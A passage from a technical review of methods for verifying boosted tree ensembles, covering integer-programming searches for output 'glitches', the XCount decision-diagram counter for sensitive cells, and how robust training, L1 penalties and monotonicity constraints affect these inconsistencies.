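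Even if Vikriti finds no glitch, the output may still rise and fall steeply within one class. To find such cases, a developer would have to remove the class condition from the integer program.

The low and middle inputs of a decision-flipping glitch differ in one feature and get different classes, so they form a sensitive pair without a gap. A model that is insensitive to a feature therefore can't have a decision-flipping glitch in that feature. A model without such glitches can still be sensitive to the feature, because a single flip is enough for sensitivity.

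### Finding the largest glitch

For the third task, Chandra and colleagues print a program that maximises

smaller jump − α × distance

and lets the solver choose α as well as the three inputs. (In one place they print "min" instead of "max", apparently by mistake.) This has two problems. First, α × distance is now a product of two variables, so the program is no longer linear. Gurobi's *Bilinear Examples* treats such products as a separate kind of constraint and switches on a setting for non-convex problems to handle them.

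Second, the program doesn't maximise the magnitude, which is the smaller jump divided by the distance. The solver can always improve the result by lowering α. If α can't be negative, the solver sets it to zero, and the program searches for the largest jump, however far apart the inputs are. If α can be negative, the objective has no upper limit.

Suppose a model has two glitches. Glitch A has a smaller jump of 3 over a distance of 0.5, so its magnitude is 6. Glitch B has a smaller jump of 1 over a distance of 0.01, so its magnitude is 100. With α at zero, the program chooses A, because 3 is more than 1.

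Repeated yes/no queries would find B:

1. Ask for a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001. The solver might return A.
2. Compute A's magnitude, 6, and ask for a glitch above 6. Only B qualifies.
3. Ask for a glitch above 100. The solver proves that there is none, so B is the steepest.

Here α is fixed in each query, so the program stays linear. The printed objective is also useful with a fixed α, because its maximum is positive exactly when a glitch steeper than α exists. Chandra and colleagues may have done something like this in their software, but they don't mention it in their description.

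### Results on 15 models

Chandra and colleagues tested Vikriti on 15 models with a limit of 5,000 seconds per search. Ten came from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, and most of the others came from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and models.

The table gives the largest magnitude found, with features scaled from 0 to 1 as before, and the results of searching each feature separately with α = 0.001. The average times leave out searches that timed out.

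| Model | Trees | Depth | Largest magnitude found | Time for that search (s) | Features with a glitch / without / timed out | Average time per feature (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 0.001 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 4 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 3 / 5 / 0 | 0.03 |
| Diabetes, robust | 20 | 4 | 0.022 | 1.24 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 0.2 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 5 | 0.112 | 540 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 0.78 |
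| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 8 | 0.11 | 401 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 29.5 |
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 60 | 8 | 0.12 | 187 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 4.5 |
| Webspam, robust | 100 | 8 | 0.116 | 2,370 | 68 / 7 / 1 | 716 |
| Webspam, ordinary | 100 | 8 | 0.115 | 427 | 98 / 1 / 0 | 393 |
| "Binary", robust | 1,000 | 5 | 0.001 | Time-out | 254 / 100 / 21 | 2,195 |
| "Binary", ordinary | 1,000 | 4 | 0.04 | Time-out | 249 / 106 / 2 | 216 |
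| Breast cancer, Kaggle | 60 | 3 | 0.1 | Time-out | 11 / 11 / 0 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy | 200 | 5 | 0.26 | Time-out | 16 / 0 / 0 | 39.4 |
| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 0.154 | 3,656 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 626 |
| Machine failure | 302 | 8 | 0.03 | Time-out | 11 / 5 / 0 | 805 |
| Steel plate defects | 500 | 5 | 2.66 | 4,459 | 19 / 2 / 0 | 585 |

Every model had a glitch in at least one feature. Across all the models, 771 features had glitches, 266 had none and 24 searches timed out. (The numbers for the robust "Binary" model add up to 375, although it has only 369 features.)

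Changing any of the ten ijcnn1 features without glitches may still flip the decision once, since Ahmad and colleagues reported that every ijcnn1 feature they checked was sensitive.

Searching features separately can succeed where a single search over all features fails. On the robust "Binary" model, the search over all features at α = 0.001 timed out without an answer, but the separate searches found glitches in 254 features. The search over all features found a glitch in each of the other 14 models.

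The steel-plate model has by far the largest reported magnitude, 2.66, in a feature abbreviated EI. Chandra and colleagues take this as a possible sign of a larger anomaly.

The other magnitudes are surprisingly small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between two inputs is at most 1, so a glitch's magnitude is at least as large as its smaller jump. If the largest magnitude in the ordinary ijcnn1 model really is 0.12, every double flip in that model includes a flip that changes the raw output by at most 0.12. The probabilities on both sides of that flip would lie between about 0.47 and 0.53, close to the decision threshold of 0.5.

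The breast cancer example described earlier suggests that the magnitudes in the table can be far too low. The example almost certainly comes from the Kaggle model, because its input has 22 features, as many as that model uses, while the other two breast cancer models use only eight. Its rescaled magnitude is about 112, but the table gives 0.1 for the Kaggle model. The search timed out with 0.1 as its best result, missing a glitch about a thousand times as steep. Chandra and colleagues don't explain the difference. This difference and the flaw in the printed program are reasons not to treat any of these magnitudes as a proven maximum. The yes/no results don't depend on that program.

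### Integer programming and SMT

Chandra and colleagues also wrote the single-feature search as an SMT formula and ran it with Z3, again with a limit of 5,000 seconds per feature.

| Model | Gurobi, average (s) | Z3, average (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.78 | 1,149 |
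| Breast cancer, Kaggle | 0.98 | 718 |

On the other ten models, Z3 finished none of the searches. For each ijcnn1 model, it timed out on all 22 features, while Gurobi found glitches in 12 and proved that the other 10 had none. On the first four models, both solvers found the same number of features with glitches.

Integer programming was clearly the better of the two methods, but the test doesn't show that SMT solvers are unsuitable for finding glitches. Chandra and colleagues used real-number arithmetic in the SMT formula and did not try describing the inputs with bits, which had made Z3 much faster when Ahmad and colleagues searched for sensitive pairs.

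### Stopping a search early

When maximising an objective, a MILP solver keeps track of the best solution found so far and an upper bound on the optimal value. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* defines the gap as the difference between the bound and the best solution's value, divided by that value. With a best value of 0.5 and a bound of 0.7, the gap is 40%. The solver sometimes finds an optimal solution early and spends the rest of the time proving that no better one exists.

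This is useful when searching for glitches because a developer may need only a clear example of a fault, and any glitch found before the time limit is valid. Five of the 15 searches for the largest glitch timed out, but each still returned a glitch. Chandra and colleagues don't give the bounds for those five searches, so it is unclear how much steeper the steepest glitches in these models might be.

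A single yes/no query ends as soon as the solver finds a glitch, so a query that times out gives neither an example nor a proof that none exists. A series of queries with rising α is more useful, because if one query times out, we still have the glitch from the previous one.

A good starting solution can also help. According to a reply in the support thread *Guorbi version 9.0.1 TimeLimit*, Gurobi returns the best solution it has at the time limit, including one supplied by the user. For a robustly trained model on which the solver was still running after a day, Kantchelian and colleagues gave it a solution from a fast approximate method and took the best result after an hour. For glitches, a program could get a starting solution by checking the training rows one at a time, as described earlier.

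### How far the search scales

Chandra and colleagues conclude that Vikriti can handle a large number of trees in a reasonable time. The two models with 1,000 trees have depths of 4 and 5, and the models with depth 8 have at most 302 trees, so the results don't show how long a search would take with 1,000 trees of depth 8. The 302-tree machine failure model could have up to 77,000 leaves, while the 1,000-tree models have at most 32,000.

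Chandra and colleagues consider the number of trees the main influence on running time, because the number of places where a glitch could occur grows exponentially with it. They base this on their result that a glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, but the number of such pairs grows only quadratically with the number of thresholds. The exponential growth comes from the combinations of leaves that the other features make possible.

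The number of trees also does not explain several of the times. The ordinary "Binary" model has 1,000 trees and took 216 seconds per feature on average, while the heart failure model has 700 trees and took 626 seconds. One likely reason is the number of guards that test each feature. The "Binary" model has at most 15,000 guards for 357 features, or about 42 per feature. The heart failure model has up to 21,700 guards for only three features, although many of them may share a threshold.

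The heart failure model has so few features that listing all the cells may be faster than integer programming. If it has 200 different thresholds per feature, it has only about eight million cells.

The matching constraints that Varshney and colleagues added to the search for sensitive pairs might help with models that have many features, because the constraints also hold across the three copies in a search for glitches in one feature. No one seems to have published a test of them on glitches.

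## Counting sensitive cells with decision diagrams

Finding one sensitive pair doesn't show how common such pairs are. It also doesn't help a bank tell whether retraining has improved a model, since a search on the retrained model may return a different pair.

Naik and colleagues therefore count the affected cells. Their program XCount, presented at the verification conference CAV in 2026, takes a tree ensemble, a set F of features, a distance d and a gap G. A cell is sensitive, as defined earlier, if some partner cell differs from it on at most d guards, all on features in F, and their raw outputs differ by more than G.

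Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two trees and the guards f0 < 3, f0 < 4, f1 < 2 and f1 < 3. Each feature has three intervals, so there are nine cells. In this example, F contains only f0, d = 1 and G = 80. When f1 is below 2, the raw output is 70 if f0 is below 3, and −15 if f0 is at least 3 but below 4. These two cells differ on one guard, f0 < 3, and their outputs are 85 apart, so each is the other's partner. No other cells qualify, so the count is 2 out of 9.

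### Turning trees into diagrams

A program can't list 10^20 cells one by one, so XCount uses decision diagrams to handle large groups of cells together. A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a function of yes/no variables. It tests one variable at each node, and every path ends in 0 or 1. Unlike an ordinary decision tree, it tests the variables in the same order on every path, stores identical parts only once and leaves out tests that don't affect the result. *Algebraic Decision Diagrams and Their Applications* (Bahar, Gaona and colleagues, 1997) extended BDDs to algebraic decision diagrams (ADDs), which allow other values at the end nodes and can therefore hold the leaf values of a tree.

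*Large Random Forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2019) explains the conversion. The program first converts the two branches below a guard, then joins them with an if-then-else operation that also puts the variables in the common order. To add two diagrams, it follows both at once and adds the numbers wherever both have reached an end node. Subtraction works the same way.

A single tree usually gives a small diagram. The second tree of the television model needs only three tests and four end nodes to cover all 27 cells. The sum of many trees is harder to store, because each combination of leaves can have a different total. Suppose the first tree outputs 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on. Three such trees have eight possible sums, and 30 have more than a billion. Each sum needs its own end node. Rounding the leaf values limits the number of different sums, but the number of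 tests above the end nodes can still grow exponentially.

Gossen and Steffen didn't run into this problem. They turned random forests with thousands of trees into single diagrams that were often much smaller than the forests. Their trees voted for classes, so many combinations of leaves gave the same result. With 100 trees and three classes, for example, there are only 5,151 possible vote counts. They then kept only the winning class at each end node and removed paths with contradictory tests. Boosted trees instead add up many different leaf values, and Naik and colleagues found that for larger boosted models, the diagram for the whole sum was slow to build and used too much memory.

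### Counting with one diagram

Naik and colleagues first describe an exact procedure that does use a single diagram for the whole ensemble:

1. Convert every tree to an ADD and add them all up.
2. Make a copy of the sum with new variables for the guards on F. The other variables stay shared, which keeps the features outside F equal.
3. Subtract the original from the copy.
4. Replace each end node with 1 if its value is above G and with 0 otherwise, which gives a BDD.
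5. Require that the two inputs differ on at most d guards.
6. Count the solutions.

As printed, this procedure counts pairs instead of cells. Each solution contains the variables of both inputs, so a cell with five partners can contribute five solutions. The procedure also subtracts in only one direction, so it counts a pair only when the copy has the higher output. In the nine-cell example, it would return 1 instead of 2.

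The error is larger for the television model. Let F contain only f3, whose thresholds are 10 and 15, with d = 2 and G = 1. If f2 is below 3, raising f3 to 15 or more increases the second tree's output by 1.8, while the first tree's output changes by at most 0.1. If f2 is 3 or more, changing f3 changes the total by at most 0.1. The sensitive cells are therefore the nine with f2 below 3. But each of the three intervals of f1 has only two pairs of cells: f3 below 10 with f3 of at least 15, and f3 from 10 to 15 with f3 of at least 15, so the printed procedure would return 6 instead of 9.

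The procedure would be correct if step 4 accepted differences in either direction and the program removed the second input's variables before step 6, keeping each cell that has at least one partner. Naik and colleagues use it only as a baseline, and their main algorithm does aim to count cells.

### Splitting the problem

XCount avoids the large diagram by fixing the features in F first. A setting consists of one interval for each feature in F. For each ordered pair of settings that differ on at most d guards, XCount solves a separate subproblem to find the values of the other features for which the first setting gives an output more than G above that of the second.

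It prunes each tree twice, once for each setting, by removing the branches that the setting rules out. It then converts the two pruned trees to ADDs and subtracts one from the other. Finally, it sums these differences over all the trees and applies the gap as a threshold, which produces a BDD that depends only on features outside F.

In this example from the television model, the first setting is f3 ≥ 15 and the second is 10 ≤ f3 < 15. The first tree tests only f3 < 10, which is false in both settings, so its two pruned versions are identical and their difference is zero. The second tree's difference is 0.6 − (−1.2) = 1.8 if f2 < 3 and zero otherwise, because its large leaf values, 10 and −10, cancel out. A diagram with the single test f2 < 3 can therefore represent the whole difference. The integer program of Varshney and colleagues benefits from the same cancellation, but with decision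 diagrams the cancellation also removes any tree that never tests a feature in F.

With G = 1, the BDD is true whenever f2 is below 3. f1 can be in any of its three intervals, so there are three solutions. Each solution represents two sensitive cells, one for each setting, so the subproblem contributes six cells. The ordering constraints on the guards are needed here too, because without them the program would count eight solutions, including impossible ones such as f1 below 7 but not below 10.

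Naik and colleagues work through a similar case with their program. The model has three trees of depth 2, trained on a diabetes dataset. The chosen feature, f2, has thresholds at 0.005, 0.009 and 0.073, which divide its range into four intervals. With d = 1, only neighbouring intervals form pairs, which gives six subproblems. The gap is 0.1.

| First setting (f2) | Second setting (f2) | Any difference above 0.1? |
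|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.009 | No |
| 0.005 to 0.009 | Up to 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.005 to 0.009 | 0.009 to 0.073 | No |
| 0.009 to 0.073 | 0.005 to 0.009 | Yes |
| 0.009 to 0.073 | Above 0.073 | No |
| Above 0.073 | 0.009 to 0.073 | Yes |

In every subproblem with a solution, the higher interval of f2 has the higher output. The final count doesn't show the direction of the change, but a user who expects the output to rise with f2 could look at the subproblems separately and count only the cases where it falls. For a feature such as income, this would separate the expected changes from the suspicious ones. Naik and colleagues don't discuss this use.

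The number of subproblems depends on F and d. One feature with 100 thresholds gives 200 subproblems at d = 1. Two such features have 10,201 combined settings and give 40,400 subproblems.

### Estimating the size of the union

XCount can't simply add up the cell counts from all the subproblems, because the same cell may appear in several. In the television model with d = 2, the cells with f3 of at least 15 have partners in both other intervals. Two subproblems have solutions, with six cells each, but they share three, so the correct total is nine.

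To avoid counting such cells twice, XCount uses a sampling method from *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty, 2026). The method goes through the sets one at a time and keeps a random sample of their union, including each element with the same probability p. At the end, it estimates the size of the union by dividing the sample size by p.

At first, p is 1. When a new set arrives, the program removes every element of that set from the sample, then draws a sample from the whole set. Without the removal, elements that belong to several sets would have several chances to enter the sample. If the sample reaches a fixed limit, the program discards each element with probability 1/2 and halves p.

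Suppose the limit is 6,600, the first set has 5,000 cells, and the second has 8,000, of which 3,000 are also in the first. After the first set, the sample contains about 5,000 cells. For the second set, the program removes the 3,000 shared cells and would then add all 8,000, for a total of 10,000. This is over the limit, so the program halves p to 0.5 and keeps about 5,000 cells. The estimate is 5,000 / 0.5 = 10,000, which is the size of the union.

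Decision diagrams suit this method because they make it quick to count solutions and draw random ones. The program works up from the end nodes and computes, for each node, the share of assignments below it that lead to 1. To draw a solution, it starts at the top and chooses each branch with probability proportional to its share. If the shares below a node's two branches are 0.6 and 0.2, it takes the first branch with probability 0.75.

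Meel and colleagues use a binomial distribution to decide how many elements to draw from each set, as if each element were chosen independently. In *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter*, Soos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) found binomial sampling far too slow for sets with around 2^100 elements. They switched to the Poisson distribution, which is easier to sample from but can draw the same element more than once. XCount uses their version.

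### The guarantee and its exceptions

The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. Naik and colleagues state that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the true count. The limit on the sample size is the larger of two numbers:

12 × ln(24/δ) / ε² and 6 × (ln(6/δ) + ln m)

Here m is the number of subproblems. For ε = δ = 0.1, the first number is 12 × 5.48 / 0.01, or about 6,600. The second is about 108 even with a million subproblems, so in practice the first sets the limit. Halving ε quadruples the limit, while reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 less than doubles it.

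For large counts, the estimate should be much more accurate than the guarantee requires. The final sample usually contains about 3,300 to 6,600 cells, which gives a typical random error of 1.2% to 1.7%.

The printed proof has a gap that is easy to close. It uses the same bound on the probability of a large error for every value at which p might end. Once p can be halved more than twice, these bounds add up to more than the proof allows. The proof by Soos and colleagues, which Naik and colleagues adapted, keeps the sum small enough by using the fact that large errors quickly become less likely at higher values of p.

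A more serious exception is small counts. The proof requires the true count to be at least a quarter of the limit, or about 1,600 cells at these settings. For much smaller counts the guarantee is false, because the number of cells drawn from a Poisson distribution is random even when p is 1. If a model has two sensitive cells, both from the same subproblem, the estimate is 2 in only 27% of runs and 0 in about 14%. With 100 sensitive cells, the estimate is within 10% of the truth in about 70% of runs, not the guaranteed 90%. The binomial version keeps every cell as long as p is 1, so its small counts are exact.

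An estimate of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model is insensitive. But XCount computes the exact number of solutions for each subproblem before it draws samples. If all of these numbers are zero, no cell is sensitive at the chosen distance and gap, apart from the effect of rounding the leaf values. If F contains one feature and d is 1, a cell can have a partner only in the intervals directly below and above its own, so it appears in at most two subproblems. The true number of sensitive cells then lies between half the sum of the subproblem counts and the full sum.

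The printed algorithm also contains a mistake that would halve its estimates. It bases the size of each sample on the number of solutions, although each solution stands for two cells. It then assigns each sampled solution to one of the two settings at random, so every cell has half the intended chance of entering the sample. Doubling the solution count before sampling would correct this. The program probably does so, since its estimates were accurate in the tests.

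### How many problems XCount solved

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on their boosted-tree models for ten public datasets. For each model, they randomly chose up to eight features and checked them one at a time, which gave 3,194 problems. They always set the distance to 1 and usually set the gap to 2, but they used a gap of 0.05 for the Higgs and Supersymmetry models, which have much smaller leaf values. They limited each run to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

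They compared XCount with the single-diagram procedure and with two existing model counters, which are programs that count the solutions of logical formulas. Ganak gives exact counts, and ApproxMC gives estimates with the same kind of guarantee as XCount. The third column of the table counts every unsolved problem as taking an hour. The last column gives the average time for solved problems, calculated from the other figures.

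| Method | Problems solved | Average time with penalty (s) | Average time when solved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 1,937 | 179 |
| Formula with Ganak | 721 | 2,901 | 505 |
| Formula with ApproxMC | 579 | 3,005 | 320 |
| Single diagram | 153 | 3,428 | 19 |

XCount solved ten times as many problems as the single diagram, the weakest of the three alternatives, but only about twice as many as Ganak. The averages in the last column cover different sets of problems, so they can't be used to compare the methods' speeds on the same model. They do suggest that the single diagram either finishes in seconds or not at all, as we would expect if memory is the main obstacle.

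XCount failed on more than half of the problems. Its success rate fell as the number of guards grew, and it solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 guards. By comparison, the integer program of Varshney and colleagues never timed out, although its time limit was an hour per search. Finding one pair is still possible on many models too large for counting.

A large gap slowed SensPB's search for pairs, but XCount became slower when Naik and colleagues reduced the gap on models for the Adult dataset. This is because a small gap requires the diagrams to distinguish many more cells whose outputs differ only slightly.

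Naik and colleagues compared the estimates with Ganak's exact counts. About 99% were within 10% of the exact count, more than the guaranteed 90%. The comparison covers only problems that Ganak could solve, which are probably among the easier ones. Errors should typically be below 2% for large counts, so the few estimates that were off by more than 10% may be for models with few sensitive cells.

The tests provide little evidence about larger sets of features or longer distances. With one feature and d = 1, a model has at most two subproblems per threshold, and the solution sets overlap little. Checking two features together, or letting one feature change by any amount as Ahmad and colleagues do, could require thousands of subproblems.

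### Which parts of the method help

Naik and colleagues also switched off parts of XCount to see how much each contributes. They used 40 models for the Adult dataset and checked every feature in each model, which gave 509 problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full XCount | 345 |
| Exact counting instead of sampling | 289 |
| Adding up all the trees before subtracting | 197 |
| Single diagram | 68 |
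| Subproblems as formulas, solved with Ganak | 33 |

Splitting the problem doesn't help without decision diagrams. The version that gave the subproblems to Ganak as formulas solved 312 fewer problems than the full XCount, even though it didn't have to combine the results. Without subtracting tree by tree, XCount solved 148 fewer problems, probably because the large sums that the subtraction would have cancelled had to fit in memory first.

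Sampling increased the number of solved problems by only 56. Without it, a user who needs an exact count could still solve 84% as many problems, at least on models like these, and would avoid the trouble with small counts.

### What the count measures

The share of cells that are sensitive can differ greatly from the share of people or inputs affected. Suppose a model tests only age, from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 30, 31, 32 and 60. If the two cells between 30 and 32 are sensitive, they make up 40% of the five cells but only 2% of the age range.

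*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* presents an earlier method, BoxQTE, that weights each box of inputs by its volume instead of counting cells. It considers only inputs for which the model's confidence is above a chosen level, and computes the share whose class can't change when a protected attribute changes and the other features move slightly.

BoxQTE also gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds that tighten as it runs. Suppose it has identified 10% of the input space as low-confidence and examined high-confidence boxes covering another 60%, of which 6 percentage points are unfair. The remaining 30% is unknown. The share of fair inputs is then at least (60 − 6) / 90 = 60% and at most (90 − 6) / 90 = 93%. The method must search combinations of leaves, whose number grows exponentially. Its developers tested it on models with 50 trees of depth 3.

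Volume can give too much weight to rare inputs. If one very rich applicant extends the income range to ten million, almost all of the volume belongs to incomes that hardly anyone has. Counting cells reduces this problem because training places thresholds between data points, which tends to create narrower intervals where there are more data. But most cells still contain no data, and XCount gives them the same weight as the others.

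Cell counts also depend on thresholds that have no effect on any decision. In the television model with F = {f3}, d = 1 and G = 1, six of the 27 cells (22%) are sensitive, all with f2 below 3. A developer could add 64 trees that each test f2 against a different threshold above 3 and return 0 in both leaves. Its output would not change for any input, but the model would have 603 cells, and the share of sensitive ones would fall to just under 1%. If the 64 new thresholds were below 3 instead, 390 of the 603 cells (65%) would be sensitive.

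Extra thresholds on f3 can change which inputs count as sensitive. An input with f2 = 2 and f3 = 11 lies in a sensitive cell because only the guard f3 < 15 separates its cell from one with a much higher output. If the model also had a guard f3 < 12 that didn't affect the output, two guards would separate the two cells, so the input would no longer be sensitive at d = 1, even though the distance from 11 to 15 is the same.

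These effects matter most when comparing models. When Naik and colleagues compare models trained with different amounts of regularisation (a penalty on complexity), they use the thresholds of all the models together for each count, so every model has the same cells. The shares still depend on which models are compared, but no model gains an advantage from having more thresholds of its own.

### A limit of 1%

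Suppose a regulator adopts the limit that Naik and colleagues suggest, 1% of the input space. With ε = 0.1, the regulator could accept the model if the estimate were at most 0.9% and reject it if the estimate were above 1.1%, with the chosen level of confidence. For estimates in between, the bank would have to repeat the count with a smaller ε. The sampling error is manageable, and the regulator could demand a much lower failure probability than 10% with little extra computation.

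Deciding what the 1% refers to is harder. If it means 1% of a model's own cells, a lender could pass by adding thresholds where the model isn't sensitive, as in the television example. The threshold-based distance would also let the lender hide a large jump in output by spreading it over several thresholds. And since the gap applies to raw outputs, some of the counted cells might have no partner with a different decision, so a model could fail even if changing the chosen feature never changes its decision.

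A regulator could prevent some of this by fixing the intervals in advance, for example one year for age and a set amount for income, and stating how far a feature may move in those units. XCount would then have to add these intervals to the model's thresholds, which would make the problem larger. It would also have to weight each cell by its size. Naik and colleagues have not tested this version.

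For a single feature, a bank could instead check its own applicants one at a time, as described earlier, and report the share whose decision could change if only that feature changed. This percentage would count people, though not future applicants, and adding thresholds that have no effect wouldn't change it.

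## How training affects inconsistencies

The methods described so far look for inconsistencies in finished models. To prevent them during training, developers need to know what causes them. There are three plausible causes:

- Thresholds on the same feature in different trees can fall very close together, because boosting doesn't check how far a new threshold is from earlier ones. Two nearby thresholds can produce a steep rise and fall.
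- A leaf may contain only a few training points, so its value may reflect noise.
- In cells without training data, the output is a sum of leaf values that the algorithm fitted to points elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these contributes. Chandra and colleagues conjectured that most glitches come from missing data but didn't test this, and no later test seems to exist. A test would have to compare how often glitches occur in empty and in occupied cells. Showing that glitches lie in empty cells wouldn't be enough, because most cells are empty.

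Indirect evidence suggests that small changes often flip a decision by moving the input to a combination of leaves that training never covered. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* describes a boosted model for a housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 rows. The model has only eight trees but 385,214 possible combinations of leaves, so at least 94% of the combinations contain no data. The paper's method for flagging unusual combinations detected manipulated inputs better than four other approaches, including general anomaly detectors. But an attack program chose those inputs, so they may not be typical of flips in general.

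### Training against small changes

Ordinary training scores a threshold by how well it separates the training points, even if many of them lie right beside it. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes scoring it by the worst result possible when each point can move by up to ε. In the paper's example with ten points, a threshold on one feature classifies eight correctly, but small shifts could make all ten wrong. A threshold on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but still gets seven right after any such shift, so robust training chooses it.

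Only points within ε of a threshold can cross it. Finding the worst combination of their moves is still NP-hard in general, so for boosted trees the algorithm tries only four cases: no point moves, all the nearby points end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all switch sides. It uses the lowest of the four scores.

This protects the area around each training point. If no training point lies within ε of a threshold, the threshold gets the same score as in ordinary training. The algorithm also doesn't compare thresholds across trees. It therefore gives no guarantee against glitches, especially in cells without data.

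The table combines Chen and colleagues' results with the glitch magnitudes that Chandra and colleagues found in models from the same team with the same numbers of trees. Each entry lists the value for the ordinary model first and the robust model second.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average distance to nearest flip | Largest glitch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% / 97.8% | 0.201 / 0.406 | 0.07 / 0.018 |
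| Diabetes | 77.3% / 78.6% | 0.047 / 0.114 | 0.112 / 0.022 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% / 95.9% | 0.031 / 0.037 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Webspam | 99.2% / 98.3% | 0.024 / 0.049 | 0.115 / 0.116 |

The webspam distances come from an attack program, so they are upper estimates. The table leaves out a fifth pair, the "Binary" models, because both searches for the largest glitch timed out.

The largest glitch was about four times smaller in the robust breast cancer model and five times smaller in the robust diabetes model. It was nearly the same size in the two ijcnn1 models, where robust training had also barely increased the distance to the nearest flip. On webspam, robust training doubled that distance, but the largest glitch stayed the same size.

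One possible explanation is that robust training helps near the data but not elsewhere. In the earlier webspam comparison, the ordinary model had glitches near test inputs and the robust model had none. But among random inputs from the whole feature space, monotonicity breaches were more than twice as common in the robust model. These results fit the explanation, but a single pair of models can't establish it.

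The magnitudes are not proven maxima. The searches of individual features are more reliable, and they show a smaller effect. For breast cancer, three of the eight features had a glitch in the ordinary model and one did in the robust model. For diabetes, the counts were eight and six out of eight, and for ijcnn1 they were 12 out of 22 in both models. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one pair of models per dataset.

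The effect on accuracy also varies. Accuracy rose slightly on the two small medical datasets but fell from 76.0% to 70.9% on Higgs and from 96.5% to 88.0% on Cod-RNA. On some datasets, Chen and colleagues had to allow deeper trees to keep accuracy comparable, and deeper trees also make a model harder to verify.

Another way to train robust trees is to expand the training data in each boosting round with inputs that fool the current model. Kantchelian and colleagues did this and reported no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that it made the model harder to fool by changing a few features, but easier to fool with small changes spread over many features. They suspect that the first few trees remained a weakness because the algorithm trained them before it had added many inputs that fooled the model.

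*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) builds each tree by minimising the error that an attacker could cause, and lets the user describe what the attacker can change. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that this flexibility makes training slower, because a solver must run for every split. A later method, GROOT, computes the worst case more efficiently. Tests of these methods have focused on robustness, so their effect on glitches and feature sensitivity is unclear.

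### Penalising leaf values

Naik and colleagues studied whether regularisation reduces the number of sensitive cells. XGBoost can add this penalty to the training error for each tree:

γ × (number of leaves) + a × (sum of |w|) + ½ × λ × (sum of w²)

Here w stands for the leaf values. The study varied a, the strength of the L1 penalty. This penalty changes the earlier formula for the best leaf value. If the sum of first derivatives, G, is between −a and a, the leaf value is zero. Otherwise, the penalty moves G towards zero by a before the algorithm divides by H + λ.

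For a yes/no classifier with the usual logistic error, each training point contributes between −1 and 1 to G, so with a = 10, a leaf with ten or fewer points always gets the value zero. A leaf with 1,000 points and G = 100 keeps 90% of its value. The penalty acts most strongly on leaves with little data, so this study comes closest to testing whether such leaves cause inconsistencies.

Naik and colleagues found that models trained on the Adult dataset tended to have fewer sensitive cells as the penalty increased. They trained models with depths of 3 and 4, with 20, 30 and 40 trees, and with penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 10, and counted sensitive cells for each of 13 features separately. This gave 78 configurations of depth, number of trees and feature. The finding excludes configurations in which the unpenalised model had no sensitive cells or a model didn't use the feature.

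The penalty barely reduced predictive performance. For the largest models, accuracy was 85.9% at all four penalties. Accuracy is not very informative here, because the reported precision and recall imply that always predicting the more common class would be right about 84% of the time. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, barely changed either, from 0.872 without the penalty to 0.871 with the strongest one.

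However, the fall in the counts may partly result from how the study measured sensitivity. A cell counted as sensitive if changing the chosen feature could change the raw output by more than 0.5. If the model has no constant term, shrinking all the leaf values by the same factor would make fewer changes exceed 0.5, but just as many would flip the decision. Counting changes of class as well would show whether the penalty makes decisions more consistent or only shrinks the outputs.

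### Monotonicity constraints

A developer who knows which way a feature should affect the output can enforce that direction during training. In XGBoost, the developer assigns each feature a 1 for an increasing relationship, −1 for a decreasing one or 0 for no constraint (*Monotonic Constraints*).

For an increasing feature, XGBoost rejects any split that would give the lower side a higher value than the upper side. It also prevents splits further down the tree from undoing this order. If the two sides have values of 0.2 and 0.6, their midpoint, 0.4, becomes the maximum for all later leaves on the lower side and the minimum for those on the upper side. Every tree is then monotonic in the feature, and so is their sum. With this constraint, tree B in the admissions example could not lower the score for grades above 8.68.

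The constraint therefore rules out all glitches in that feature. Chandra and colleagues leave open how to train models without glitches, but this is already possible for features with a known direction. If the grade and the exam score both have increasing constraints, the output can't fall when both rise together. This excludes some double flips that the definition of a glitch doesn't cover because they involve two features.

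Under the constraint, a higher income can no longer turn an approval into a refusal. The model can still be sensitive to income, and may switch abruptly from refusal to approval as income rises.

According to XGBoost's documentation, constraints may also produce needlessly shallow trees with the faster "hist" and "approx" methods, which consider fewer candidate thresholds.

### Checking constrained models of earthquake damage

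Kumar checked whether such constraints are enough for the earthquake models described earlier. Their four features are groundwater depth, distance to an open slope such as a riverbank, steepness of the ground and strength of shaking. The models should obey four rules:

- **Groundwater:** predict no spreading if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** never predict a lower risk for stronger shaking.
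- **Distance:** predict no spreading more than 2.5 km from an open slope if the shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** predict no spreading under the same conditions if the slope of the ground is also below 0.1%. (Any model that obeys the distance rule obeys this one too.)

Besides XGBoost, Kumar tested explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up one curve per feature and terms for pairs of features.

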